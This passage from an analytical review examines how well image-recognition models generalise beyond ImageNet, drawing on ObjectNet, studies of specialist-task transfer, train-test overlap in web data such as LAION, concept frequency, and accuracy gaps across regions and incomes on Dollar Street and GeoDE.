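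The team tested six well-known models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 categories that the two datasets share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of those categories. ResNet-152, for example, was right only 29% of the time. Newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap didn't shrink. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95% of the objects.

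Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures. Eight pictures per category raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per category had typically added about 37 points. They concluded that the difficulty came from the varied poses and settings, not from a quirk of the pictures that a model could learn quickly.

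The gap in ResNet-152's accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for viewpoints, and 20 for rotations. On images taken only under the better conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its usual level.

But the method exaggerates these effects. The team ranked the rooms from best to worst separately for each category, then averaged the results at each rank. Each category has only about 40 pictures per room, so even if a model were right 29% of the time in every room, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst. Chance matters less in categories that are very easy or very hard, so some of the measured effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

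*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of rotation better. It used pictures of 51 computer-modelled objects, upright and rotated, with no background, and offered a choice of two names for each. Five vision networks were almost perfect on the upright objects. On the rotated ones, people scored 98.9% and the best network scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated poses because another network failed on them, but even on the rest the best network scored only 82%.

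The same study also tested several multimodal language models, all now long out of date. GPT-4 and Claude models lost accuracy on the rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%.

### Whether clutter explains the drop

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that the ObjectNet test confused two tasks. ImageNet pictures usually show a single object, while ObjectNet pictures often show several. If a picture labeled "banana" also shows a keyboard and the model answers "keyboard", the test counts the answer as an error even though it correctly describes part of the picture. Borji therefore drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and gave the models only what was inside the box. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

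The boxes added 20 to 30 points in Borji's runs. But Borji's scores on the full pictures were lower than the 2019 ones, possibly because the two teams prepared the pictures differently. Compared with the 2019 scores, the boxes recovered only 10 to 15 points, which leaves roughly 25 to 35 points of the original 40-to-45-point gap. Borji estimates that even a 30-point gain over the 2019 scores would have left a gap of at least 15 points.

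Cropping to the boxes may overcorrect for clutter, because the ImageNet scores in this comparison came from uncropped pictures and a box gives the model the object's location, which a domestic robot would not have. But Borji also found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and pictures too dark for a person to identify the object easily, all of which make the models look worse than they are. The 95% human score suggests that these flaws account for only a few points. Clutter therefore explains a substantial part of the drop but not all of it.

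### ObjectNet scores since 2019

Models trained on billions of web images have since recovered most of the lost accuracy. Google's BASIC reached 82.3% in zero-shot classification on the shared categories. According to *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021), its developers reused ImageNet's category names and phrases and suspected that names written for ObjectNet would have raised the score. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% for the Meta model of the same name and 88.0% for Google's SigLIP 2. *IronViT* (2026) compared models' zero-shot performance on ImageNet and four of its variants, but not on ObjectNet, and these two still had the highest average scores.

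Both models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, where they get about 85%. But ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them similar breeds of dog, while the usual version of ObjectNet has only the 113 that the two datasets share, so the higher scores don't show that random poses are easier to recognize than ordinary ones. Meta's researchers warn that this version favors models that do well on ImageNet's categories. When they used all 313 ObjectNet categories, their model's score fell to 79.0%.

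*DINOv3* (2025), which describes another Meta model, includes a comparison closer to the 2019 experiment. The researchers left each model unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output for ImageNet pictures, and then tested that classifier on ObjectNet:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
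| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 69.0% | 18.9 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 54.5% | 30.3 |

The two columns cover different sets of categories, so the gaps between them aren't strictly comparable with the 40-to-45-point gaps of 2019. But the top five models are within two points of each other on ImageNet and almost 14 points apart on ObjectNet. DINOv3 scores only slightly higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet's scraped images, and much higher on ObjectNet, where poses and settings vary.

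These results favour the coverage argument, since the best models trained mainly on web data. Perception Encoder trained on 5.4 billion web image-text pairs and then on 22 million videos. The videos raised its zero-shot score by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and 0.2 on ImageNet, perhaps because they show objects from more angles than photographs do.

### Random poses and everyday ones

Barbu and colleagues concluded that many applications would perform much worse than traditional benchmarks indicate. A drop in accuracy on randomly posed objects can't establish this, because people don't encounter objects in random poses. Kettles are usually upright and in kitchens, so it is often sensible for a model to use the room as a clue.

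Suppose a model recognises 90% of kettles that stand upright in kitchens and 40% of all others. Upright kettles in kitchens might make up 95% of the kettle pictures online, 85% of the kettles people see and 5% of those in ObjectNet. The model would then score 87.5% on a web test, 82.5% in everyday use and 42.5% on ObjectNet. The web test would overestimate everyday accuracy by 5 points, and ObjectNet would underestimate it by 40.

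ObjectNet also has gaps, because the team left out anything that workers couldn't safely pick up and turn, such as stoves. But it has an advantage over scraped datasets, because the team knows how it chose the rooms, viewpoints and rotations, and labelled every picture with them. A tester who knew how often each combination occurs in homes could reweight the pictures to match those frequencies, though only approximately, because some workers didn't follow the instructions exactly.

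### Six practical tasks

Fang and colleagues changed the kind of task as well as the images. They chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes from images that did not come from the web, including one from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. The team tested 19 model designs already trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracy ranging from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4% (EfficientNet B4). They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on labelled images for each task. They tried many training settings for every model and kept the best result.

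They then fitted a line to the scores of the models above 70% on ImageNet. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point on ImageNet brought an extra point on the task.

| Task | Slope | VGG-13 (71.6% on ImageNet) | EfficientNet B4 (83.4%) | Best of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
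| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.05 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.02 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 93.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 |

All the scores are out of 100, but only those for the animals, leaves and satellite images are plain accuracy. EfficientNet B4 scores almost 12 points higher than VGG-13 on ImageNet but slightly lower on four of the six tasks.

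In 2019, Kornblith and two colleagues had reported the opposite for 12 other datasets, on which better ImageNet models gave steady gains. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. They also applied their own method to one of the 12, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories. They again found a strong link with ImageNet accuracy, so the method doesn't explain the contrast. Having few categories doesn't explain it either, and the two groups of datasets were similar in size.

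Their proposed explanation resembles the criticism in V-IRL. They suggest that a developer with enough web images and a large enough model can do well on most tests made of scraped images, because those tests sample the same source. Even training on the entire web does not guarantee good results on images from elsewhere.

### Ceilings and small samples

A flat line doesn't always mean that progress has failed to carry over. If even a mediocre model gets nearly everything right on a task, better models have little room to improve. This happened with the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%.

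A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the eye results. Fang and colleagues submitted some of their models to Kaggle, the competition website that had hosted the task. With larger images, more training data and more varied alterations of the training pictures, their Inception-ResNet v2 scored 0.896 out of 1 on the hidden test. A model of the same design in the winning entry scored 0.927, and the complete entry, which combined several models, reached 0.936. Better results were possible, but they came from changes in training and from combining models. Cassava leaves left less room for improvement. The winner's three models scored between 88.8% and 89.5% individually and 91.3% together.

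The two tasks with the most room for improvement have the steepest slopes, as expected if ceilings flattened some of the others. But both slopes depend heavily on one small model, DeiT-tiny. Without it, the published scores give a slope of about 0.01 for proteins instead of 0.29, and a slightly negative slope for camera traps. The six correlations range from 0.05 to 0.44, and with only 14 of the 19 models above 70% on ImageNet, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The data don't show reliable gains on any of the six tasks, but there are too few models to rule out modest gains.

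How closely results match ImageNet also depends on the measure. The melanoma competition scored models on how well they ranked cancerous images above harmless ones. The same models followed their ImageNet order more closely when they were scored on plain accuracy.

How closely a dataset resembles ImageNet explains little about how well scores carry over to it. The six datasets are further from ImageNet than the 12 scraped ones on a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. But among the six, microscope images, which look nothing like ImageNet's pictures, had the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of leaves had a slope near zero.

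### Specialist images and newer models

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), the closest repetition with more recent models, tested 46 models on nine ecology tasks, whose images include drone footage, pressed plants and microscope pictures of plankton. Stevens left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their output. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores on these tasks. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.42, where 1 would mean that both scores put the models in the same order.

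According to Stevens, a person choosing between two of these leading models by ImageNet score would pick the worse one about 30% of the time. This figure is probably too low, because Stevens used Spearman's rank correlation in a formula meant for Kendall's. If the scores were normally distributed, the figure would be about 36%.

Even the best model averaged only 43.5 out of 100, so the benchmark still has room to measure improvement. Some tasks, however, are too hard to separate the models well. On plankton, the best model in each family scored between 2.1 and 4.2, and guessing would give 2.1. The images also come from different kinds of sources. Stevens lists one of the nine datasets as scraped from the web and several as citizen science, in which volunteers choose what to photograph.

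ImageNet scores rank models poorly on the ecology tasks, but models trained on web images still do well. SigLIP 2 came first on both ImageNet and the ecology average, and the only models to set a new record on the ecology tasks when they came out were CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, all trained on image-text pairs from the web. Fang and colleagues had earlier found something similar when they fine-tuned CLIP models. For the two model designs they could compare directly, CLIP's web training gave better results than ImageNet training on camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves, but not on the other three tasks.

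Results on medical images are also mixed. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DINOv3, which was trained only on ordinary images, on scans and other medical images. DINOv3 beat some specialised medical models on several tasks but did poorly on pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET scans. Larger versions were not reliably better than smaller ones.

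Such tasks may not reveal much about open-world models. Most people can't grade eye damage or locate proteins in a cell either, though they know the visual world. Fine-tuning also gives a model thousands of labelled examples (14,071 for the camera traps and 46,372 for melanoma), so these are not zero-shot tests. The camera traps come closest to testing the open-world claim, because they show animals that people know by name, in places where animals live, and a motion sensor triggers the camera. Their results were also the most favourable to web data. A large CLIP model reached 83.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 78.5% for the best of the 19 ImageNet models.

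### Separating the source from the task

The 12 scraped datasets and the six practical ones differed in both image source and task, and either difference could have flattened the slopes. The scraped datasets covered food, cars and other everyday things, while the practical ones mostly involved scientific or medical diagnosis. Separating the two effects would require scraped images for a specialist task, such as cassava leaves found through a search engine, or everyday objects in pictures that nobody had posted online.

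ObjectNet consists of commissioned photographs of everyday objects. Its categories overlap with ImageNet's, so the task is nearly the same, but the pose, viewpoint and room change along with the source of the images. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet therefore measures how much models depended on typical poses and settings more than how well they would do on ordinary pictures from people's homes. As a partial check, a tester could decide in advance to use each picture's labels to select only objects that stand upright in their usual room, then compare a model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on ImageNet. Few pictures would qualify, but any remaining gap would have less to do with pose and more to do with whose objects they were and why someone photographed them.

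## Whether web-trained models generalise or have seen similar images

Models trained on web images now recognise most ObjectNet pictures and many sketches that older models misclassified. They may have learned what objects look like in general, or their training images may have included similar sketches and odd viewpoints. A test of sketches is "shifted" for a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. But the web is full of clip art, colouring pages and cartoons, so the same test may not be shifted for a model trained on web images.

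In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for the training image most similar to each test image, using the cosine similarity of CLIP's image vectors. For 98% of the roughly 51,000 sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, which covers ImageNet's categories, the closest match was in the web dataset LAION-400M rather than in ImageNet's training set. LAION's size alone doesn't explain this, because the figure for ImageNet's own validation images was only 17%.

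Suppose a test includes a pencil sketch of a kettle. If the training set contains a copy of that sketch, the model may have memorised it. If the training set contains very similar sketches of kettles (near neighbours), the model needs to generalise only slightly. If it contains few sketches of kettles but millions of sketches of other things, the model only has to combine a familiar style with an object it has mostly seen in photographs. Researchers have tested these possibilities separately, with different results.

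### Copies of test images

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION-400M for copies of test images from five common collections. The share of test images with an identical or nearly identical match ranged from 1.8% in Flickr30k to 10.7% in Open Images. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled 67.7% of the 2,281 ImageNet validation images that had a nearly identical match, compared with 54.8% of a random set of the same size.

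This barely affects the overall score, because these pictures make up less than 5% of the test. Leaving them out lowers the model's accuracy from 54.2% to 53.5%. Memory may not account for the whole 13-point advantage, because pictures that many websites copy, such as product shots, could be easier to recognise.

Copies can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 validation pictures in ImageNet that were identical to training pictures, and 778 of them were labelled differently in the two sets. A photograph of a monitor on a desk could reasonably be labelled as either object. A standard network trained on ImageNet was right on 29% of those 778 pictures, compared with 80% of the whole test, apparently because it had memorised the training labels.

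The number of near duplicates found depends heavily on how researchers look for them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with a different version of CLIP and found near duplicates in LAION-400M for only 70 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They also found them for 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch pictures, about 3% of that test, but for none of ObjectNet's.

Overlap between training and test images seems to matter more for recent multimodal models, which give written answers to questions about images. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) compared their own collection of training data with three other public ones. Between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in the other three also appeared in common benchmarks, compared with 1.02% in FineVision. When the team removed the matches and retrained a small model on each collection, average scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points for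 the other three and by 1.6 points for FineVision, but the ranking of the four collections did not change.

The team retrained the models, which gives better evidence than comparing copied and uncopied pictures, but the results may still overstate the role of memory. The matching software sometimes flagged charts that used the same template but showed different numbers, so the team probably removed some legitimate training material.

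Overlap varies enormously from one benchmark to another:

- *Bee* (2025) reports possible overlaps with its training data for only 29 of 66,682 test samples.
- *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC, a Vietnamese captioning dataset, nearly duplicate images in another Vietnamese dataset's training set.
- *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search that flagged almost no images in PathVQA, whose pictures come from scanned pathology textbooks.

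The methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a low figure for one benchmark clearly says little about another.

*MMBench-Live* (2026) proposes continually replacing the test. A model can't have memorised a picture that didn't exist when it was trained, but it may have seen many similar ones. A model tested on a new sketch of a kettle, for example, may have trained on millions of other sketches.

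### Removing the most similar images

To test the effect of near neighbours, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them from the training data and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started with LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without most of its repeated or very similar images, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that. If the closest ImageNet image to a kettle sketch had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they removed every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch. After this, no LAION image was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was.

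For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million of about 201 million images. They repeated the procedure for other tests, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects, and then for six tests at once:

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
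| Without those closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without those closest to any of six tests | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by five or six points. A conventional ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP kept an advantage of roughly 30 points, which is called its effective robustness. The researchers concluded that very similar training images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance on these tests.

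That conclusion is sound for near neighbours, but their method equalised only the distance to the closest image. The pruned LAION data still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to ImageNet-Sketch pictures was more than 90% of the limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The researchers also pointed out that if the test picture was a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data. They couldn't remove every sketch because they had no software that could reliably recognise one.

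### Training on photographs alone

Some of the same researchers built that software the following year. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images were photographs, or pictures realistic enough to keep the fine texture of real surfaces. Renditions were sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. The team trained classifiers on most of these labels and made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images they accepted as natural, or as renditions, were classified correctly.

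By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or 16 million images, are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The classifiers also selected 57 million natural images. The team trained CLIP on these alone and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. Several test sets that were supposed to contain only natural images or only renditions turned out to contain both, so the team removed the images that didn't belong.

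| 57 million training images | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger ones. That is plausible, but nobody has repeated the experiment with billions of photographs. The true loss could also be slightly larger, because the classifier used to filter the training data is 98% correct and could have left in about a million images that weren't natural.

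The results of the two experiments are consistent because each removed different images. The earlier one removed the sketches most like those in the test. When the researchers applied their classifiers to that pruned dataset, they found that at least 6.4% of it, or around 11 million images, were still renditions, so the model could still learn from other sketches how a few lines represent an object. The later model's training data contained almost no sketches. CLIP therefore seems to generalise well to new pictures in a familiar style, but much less well to a style missing from its training data.

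Neither experiment shows whether CLIP can combine a familiar style with an object that appears in its training data only in photographs. To test that, researchers would have to remove every sketch of one object, such as a kettle, from the training data and keep the sketches of everything else.

The 2024 paper's abstract overstates the case when it says that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains. An accuracy of 17.8% is low but still far better than guessing. The researchers also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so it must have learned something from the photographs that also applied to renditions.

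The model trained only on natural images was also as robust as the other LAION models on tests made of photographs, including ObjectNet. Training on renditions therefore doesn't explain why web-trained models do better on unusual poses and rooms. They could still do better because they have seen similar images, since the 57 million natural images presumably include many objects lying on their sides or seen from above. A comparable experiment would train a model only on photographs of upright objects in their usual places, then test it on photographs of objects in other poses and places.

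### How accuracy depends on frequency

Coverage is also a matter of degree, since a training set can contain ten pictures of something or ten million. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training datasets. The concepts came from 27 tests and included objects, places and activities. The team searched the captions for each concept's name, used image-tagging software to look for the concept in the pictures, and counted only the image-text pairs in which both searches found it.

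They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models on the same concepts. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*f*)

Here *f* is the number of matching pairs, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in *f* adds *b* points of accuracy. "Exponential data" in the title refers to this need to multiply the number of examples by the same factor for each equal gain in accuracy.

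As a made-up example, suppose *b* is 10 points, a dataset of 400 million pairs contains 1,000 pictures of clay hearths, and a model recognises 40% of hearths. Raising its accuracy to 70% would take three tenfold increases in the number of hearth pictures, to a million. If hearths keep the same share of the web data, the whole dataset would have to grow to 400 billion pairs, four times the size of WebLI-100B. Collecting the other 999,000 hearth pictures directly would take far less work, but it would still be expensive.

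The formula also poses a problem for the coverage argument. A dataset ten times as large would contain ten times as many hearths and ten times as many stoves with ovens. If *b* is the same for both, each gains 10 points, and the gap between them stays the same until the model can no longer improve on ovens.

Near duplicates don't explain the pattern. It remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to ImageNet's validation images, although overall accuracy fell substantially. It also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with a very different mix of concepts.

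This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found that frequency explains little of the variation in accuracy for large CLIP models. Different methods probably explain part of the disagreement. Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts with similar counts and plotted each group's average, and averages can follow a line closely even when individual concepts are scattered far from it. They also pooled 17 classification tests, on subjects from food to aircraft, whereas Wen and colleagues compared categories within ImageNet. The formula therefore predicts average accuracy for rare things better than it predicts accuracy for any one object, such as a hearth.

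Rare things may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. Udandarao and colleagues built a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, using 130,000 images from the web. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But the test includes many birds that look like other birds and aircraft that look like other aircraft, such as the Cassin's finch and the Airbus A310, which would be difficult to identify even if common. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on this test, so the gap was narrowing, contrary to what the simple formula would predict.

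Concepts that are rare in one web dataset also tend to be rare in the others. Their counts have correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 across four datasets of very different sizes. More than two-thirds of the concepts are extremely rare relative to the size of each dataset. Combining several scraped datasets would therefore do little to make up for what people seldom post.

### Zero-shot scores and images that are not on the web

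"Zero-shot" can mean that a model recognises a kind of thing it has never encountered. CLIP's benchmark scores don't establish that ability, and Udandarao and colleagues argue that they shouldn't count as zero-shot generalisation. The scores are still zero-shot in the narrower sense that the model was given no labelled examples for the test, which makes them useful to a company that has no labelled pictures of its own. But the company can't tell from the scores whether the model has seen the test's pictures, objects or styles before. With a public training set such as LAION, a tester can estimate the overlap in all three and report it beside the score.

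A model can recognise what a photograph shows even if that photograph isn't online, as long as similar ones are. ObjectNet's pictures had no near duplicates in LAION-400M even before the pruning experiment, and removing the LAION images closest to them lowered accuracy on ObjectNet by only 0.3 points, from 44.0% to 43.7%. This is encouraging for a company whose images come from its own cameras and aren't on the web, if they look like ordinary photographs of common things.

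If the company uses thermal cameras or other equipment whose images rarely appear online, the experiment with natural images is a better guide, and a high score on web photographs is weak evidence of how well the model will do. How much accuracy the model loses would depend on the equipment, so the figures for sketches can't be assumed to apply. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite one small CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy as only 7.5% on a set of camera-trap pictures and 13.0% on a set of satellite images. Unfamiliar images may be only part of the reason, because the categories in such datasets can be difficult in themselves.

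A model with a low zero-shot score can still be useful for such images. CLIP did well on Fang and colleagues' camera-trap pictures after further training on labelled examples. To train the model further, the company would need labelled images from its own cameras and would have to set some aside to test the result.

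## Whether more web data closes the gaps between countries and incomes

ObjectNet varied the poses of objects and the rooms they were in, but its pictures show the belongings of workers on one online marketplace. Dollar Street and GeoDE vary whose objects appear. Both sort their pictures by place, and Dollar Street also sorts them by income, so researchers can use them to test the coverage argument, which holds that the web contains enough of everything. If that is right, a model trained on more web data should come to recognise a Nigerian family's stove as reliably as a British family's.

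### What the two datasets contain

Dollar Street has 38,479 pictures of 289 kinds of household item, such as beds, toothbrushes and stoves, from homes in 63 countries. Professional and volunteer photographers took the pictures and recorded each household's monthly income. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the income range as $26.90 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices. Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 pictures from India and 45 from Canada.

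GeoDE has no income data, but Ramaswamy and colleagues controlled its contents more closely. They chose 40 kinds of object that they expected to look different across the world. Through the data company Appen, they paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to photograph them. Three or four countries supplied most of each region's pictures. For Africa these were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and for "the Americas" Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. The dataset's target regions exclude the United States, which supplies many scraped images.

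Contributors could submit up to three new photographs of different objects of the same kind. The instructions called for good light and a clear view, and ruled out blur, filters and recognisable people. Appen's staff checked every picture. Few people sent in stoves until the team defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. A charcoal stove or a clay hearth doesn't fit that definition, so GeoDE probably leaves out the poorest kitchens.

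Each picture cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time, so the whole dataset cost about $67,000. That is little for a technology company, but scraping costs far less per picture.

### CLIP's accuracy by region

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a small version of OpenAI's CLIP on GeoDE, along with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's pictures of the same objects.

| Region | CLIP | Classifier trained on ImageNet |
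|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Americas | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

CLIP was about 16 points more accurate than the other model in both Europe and Africa, but the gap between the two regions was about 7 points for both models. Poor photography is unlikely to explain much of that gap, since all the contributors followed the same instructions about light and framing.

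The gaps for single objects are larger. CLIP recognised 95% of the stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia. It recognised 88% of European fences but only about 60% of those from Africa and Southeast Asia. Some variation would arise by chance, so the team repeatedly divided each object's pictures at random into six groups and measured how much accuracy varied. For 31 of the 40 objects, at least one actual region fell outside the range that contained 95% of the random results. With six regions per object, chance would produce about ten such objects. When the team widened the range to 99.9%, 21 objects still had a region outside it, so most of these differences are not due to chance.

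Income and the number of burners can't fully explain the low score on East Asian stoves. GeoDE's East Asian pictures come mainly from China, Japan and South Korea, while its stoves with one or two burners come mostly from Africa and Southeast Asia.

### Progress across 98 models

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* to see whether newer models were closing these gaps. The models ranged from small networks trained on ImageNet to CLIP models trained on two billion LAION image-text pairs. For each test, the researchers plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a line. The slope is the average number of percentage points gained on that test for each extra point on ImageNet.

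| Test | Source of the images | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Scraped | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Scraped | 1.37 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | Scraped | 1.50 |
| ObjectNet | Commissioned | 1.46 |
| Dollar Street | Photographed in homes | 0.53 |

Richards and colleagues concluded that accuracy on the usual "shifted" tests had risen about 2.5 times as fast as accuracy on geographically varied pictures. They took this as evidence that the usual tests overstate real-world progress.

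Results on ObjectNet are evidence against the broader version of that conclusion. Its pictures were commissioned, yet scores on it rose as fast as scores on sketches and cartoons from the web. The slow progress on Dollar Street therefore can't be explained simply by its pictures not being scraped from the web.

The ratio of 2.5 also fits Dollar Street better than GeoDE. Accuracy rose from the weakest model to the strongest by an average of 62.8 points on ObjectNet and the sketch and artistic tests, by 33.5 points on GeoDE and by 18.9 on Dollar Street. The ratio for GeoDE is therefore about 1.9. GeoDE is an easier test, and even a small CLIP model scores above 80% on it, so scores have less room to rise.

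The paper's most striking claim is that the disparity between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street "more than tripled" as models improved. That figure compares the least accurate models with the best, and a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large disparity. Suppose a weak model is right on 5% of the African pictures and 10% of the European ones, and a better model is right on 40% and 57%. The disparity has more than tripled, from 5 percentage points to 17, but the ratio of European to African accuracy has fallen from 2 to about 1.4.

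Among models that people might have used, the increase was much smaller. ResNets, long a standard family of networks, had an average disparity of 14.5 points on Dollar Street, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the figures were 5.0 and 6.5, and there was no clear trend across the 98 models. These comparisons are rough, because the ImageNet-trained models were limited to ImageNet's category names, while the zero-shot models used the datasets' own labels.

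Better models were not closing the gap on Dollar Street, where accuracy rose almost twice as fast on the European pictures as on the African ones. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well models will do on unfamiliar images, reports a similar pattern for income. On 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, the models that the method favoured were more accurate for every income group, but they gained more points on richer homes. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on ImageNet and on Dollar Street was 0.90, so a developer who picks the best ImageNet model will usually get a better model for poor households too, though richer ones will benefit more.

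### From one billion to 100 billion pairs

Richards and colleagues could not isolate the effect of data because the 98 models differed in design and size as well as training data. Wang and colleagues isolated it by giving the same designs equal amounts of training on datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web.

They used Dollar Street and GeoDE in two ways. One was ordinary zero-shot classification, in which the model names the object. The other was to guess where a picture came from. For this, they gave a simple classifier the model's image vectors for ten pictures from each place and had it guess the origin of new ones. The results for their largest model were:

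| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the country, Dollar Street | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Error in guessing the country, GeoDE | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Error in naming objects, Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Error in naming objects, GeoDE | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Error in naming landmarks | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Error on ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
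| Disparity between income groups, Dollar Street | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
| Disparity between regions, GeoDE | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

The last tenfold increase in data clearly helped models guess where a picture came from, removing 9% of the remaining errors on Dollar Street. It removed only about 2.5% of the errors in naming Dollar Street's objects, no better than the improvement on ImageNet.

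Guessing where a photo was taken is a much less direct test of the coverage argument. A model might place a kitchen in India because of its tiles or plug sockets without recognising the stove. This ability shows that the image vectors contain more information about places, which could be useful for other tasks, but it doesn't help someone who wants an app to identify the stove.

Wang and colleagues group tests of naming what an image shows and tests of guessing where it comes from under "cultural diversity". They report that increasing the training data to 100 billion image-text pairs brought significant gains on these tests but no significant gain on "Western-centric" ones such as ImageNet. For the largest model, that difference comes mainly from the tests of guessing origins. Its gains in naming things were between 0.1 and 1.3 points on Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmarks, compared with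 0.7 on ImageNet.

They also conclude that data on this scale helps to reduce performance disparity. The regional results support this. As the data grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, GeoDE's disparity fell from 5.5 to 4.4 points for the smallest model, from 4.0 to 2.8 for the middle one and from 3.0 to 2.7 for the largest. The income results don't support it, since Dollar Street's disparity fell by 0.9 points for the smallest and largest models but rose by 0.6 for the middle one.

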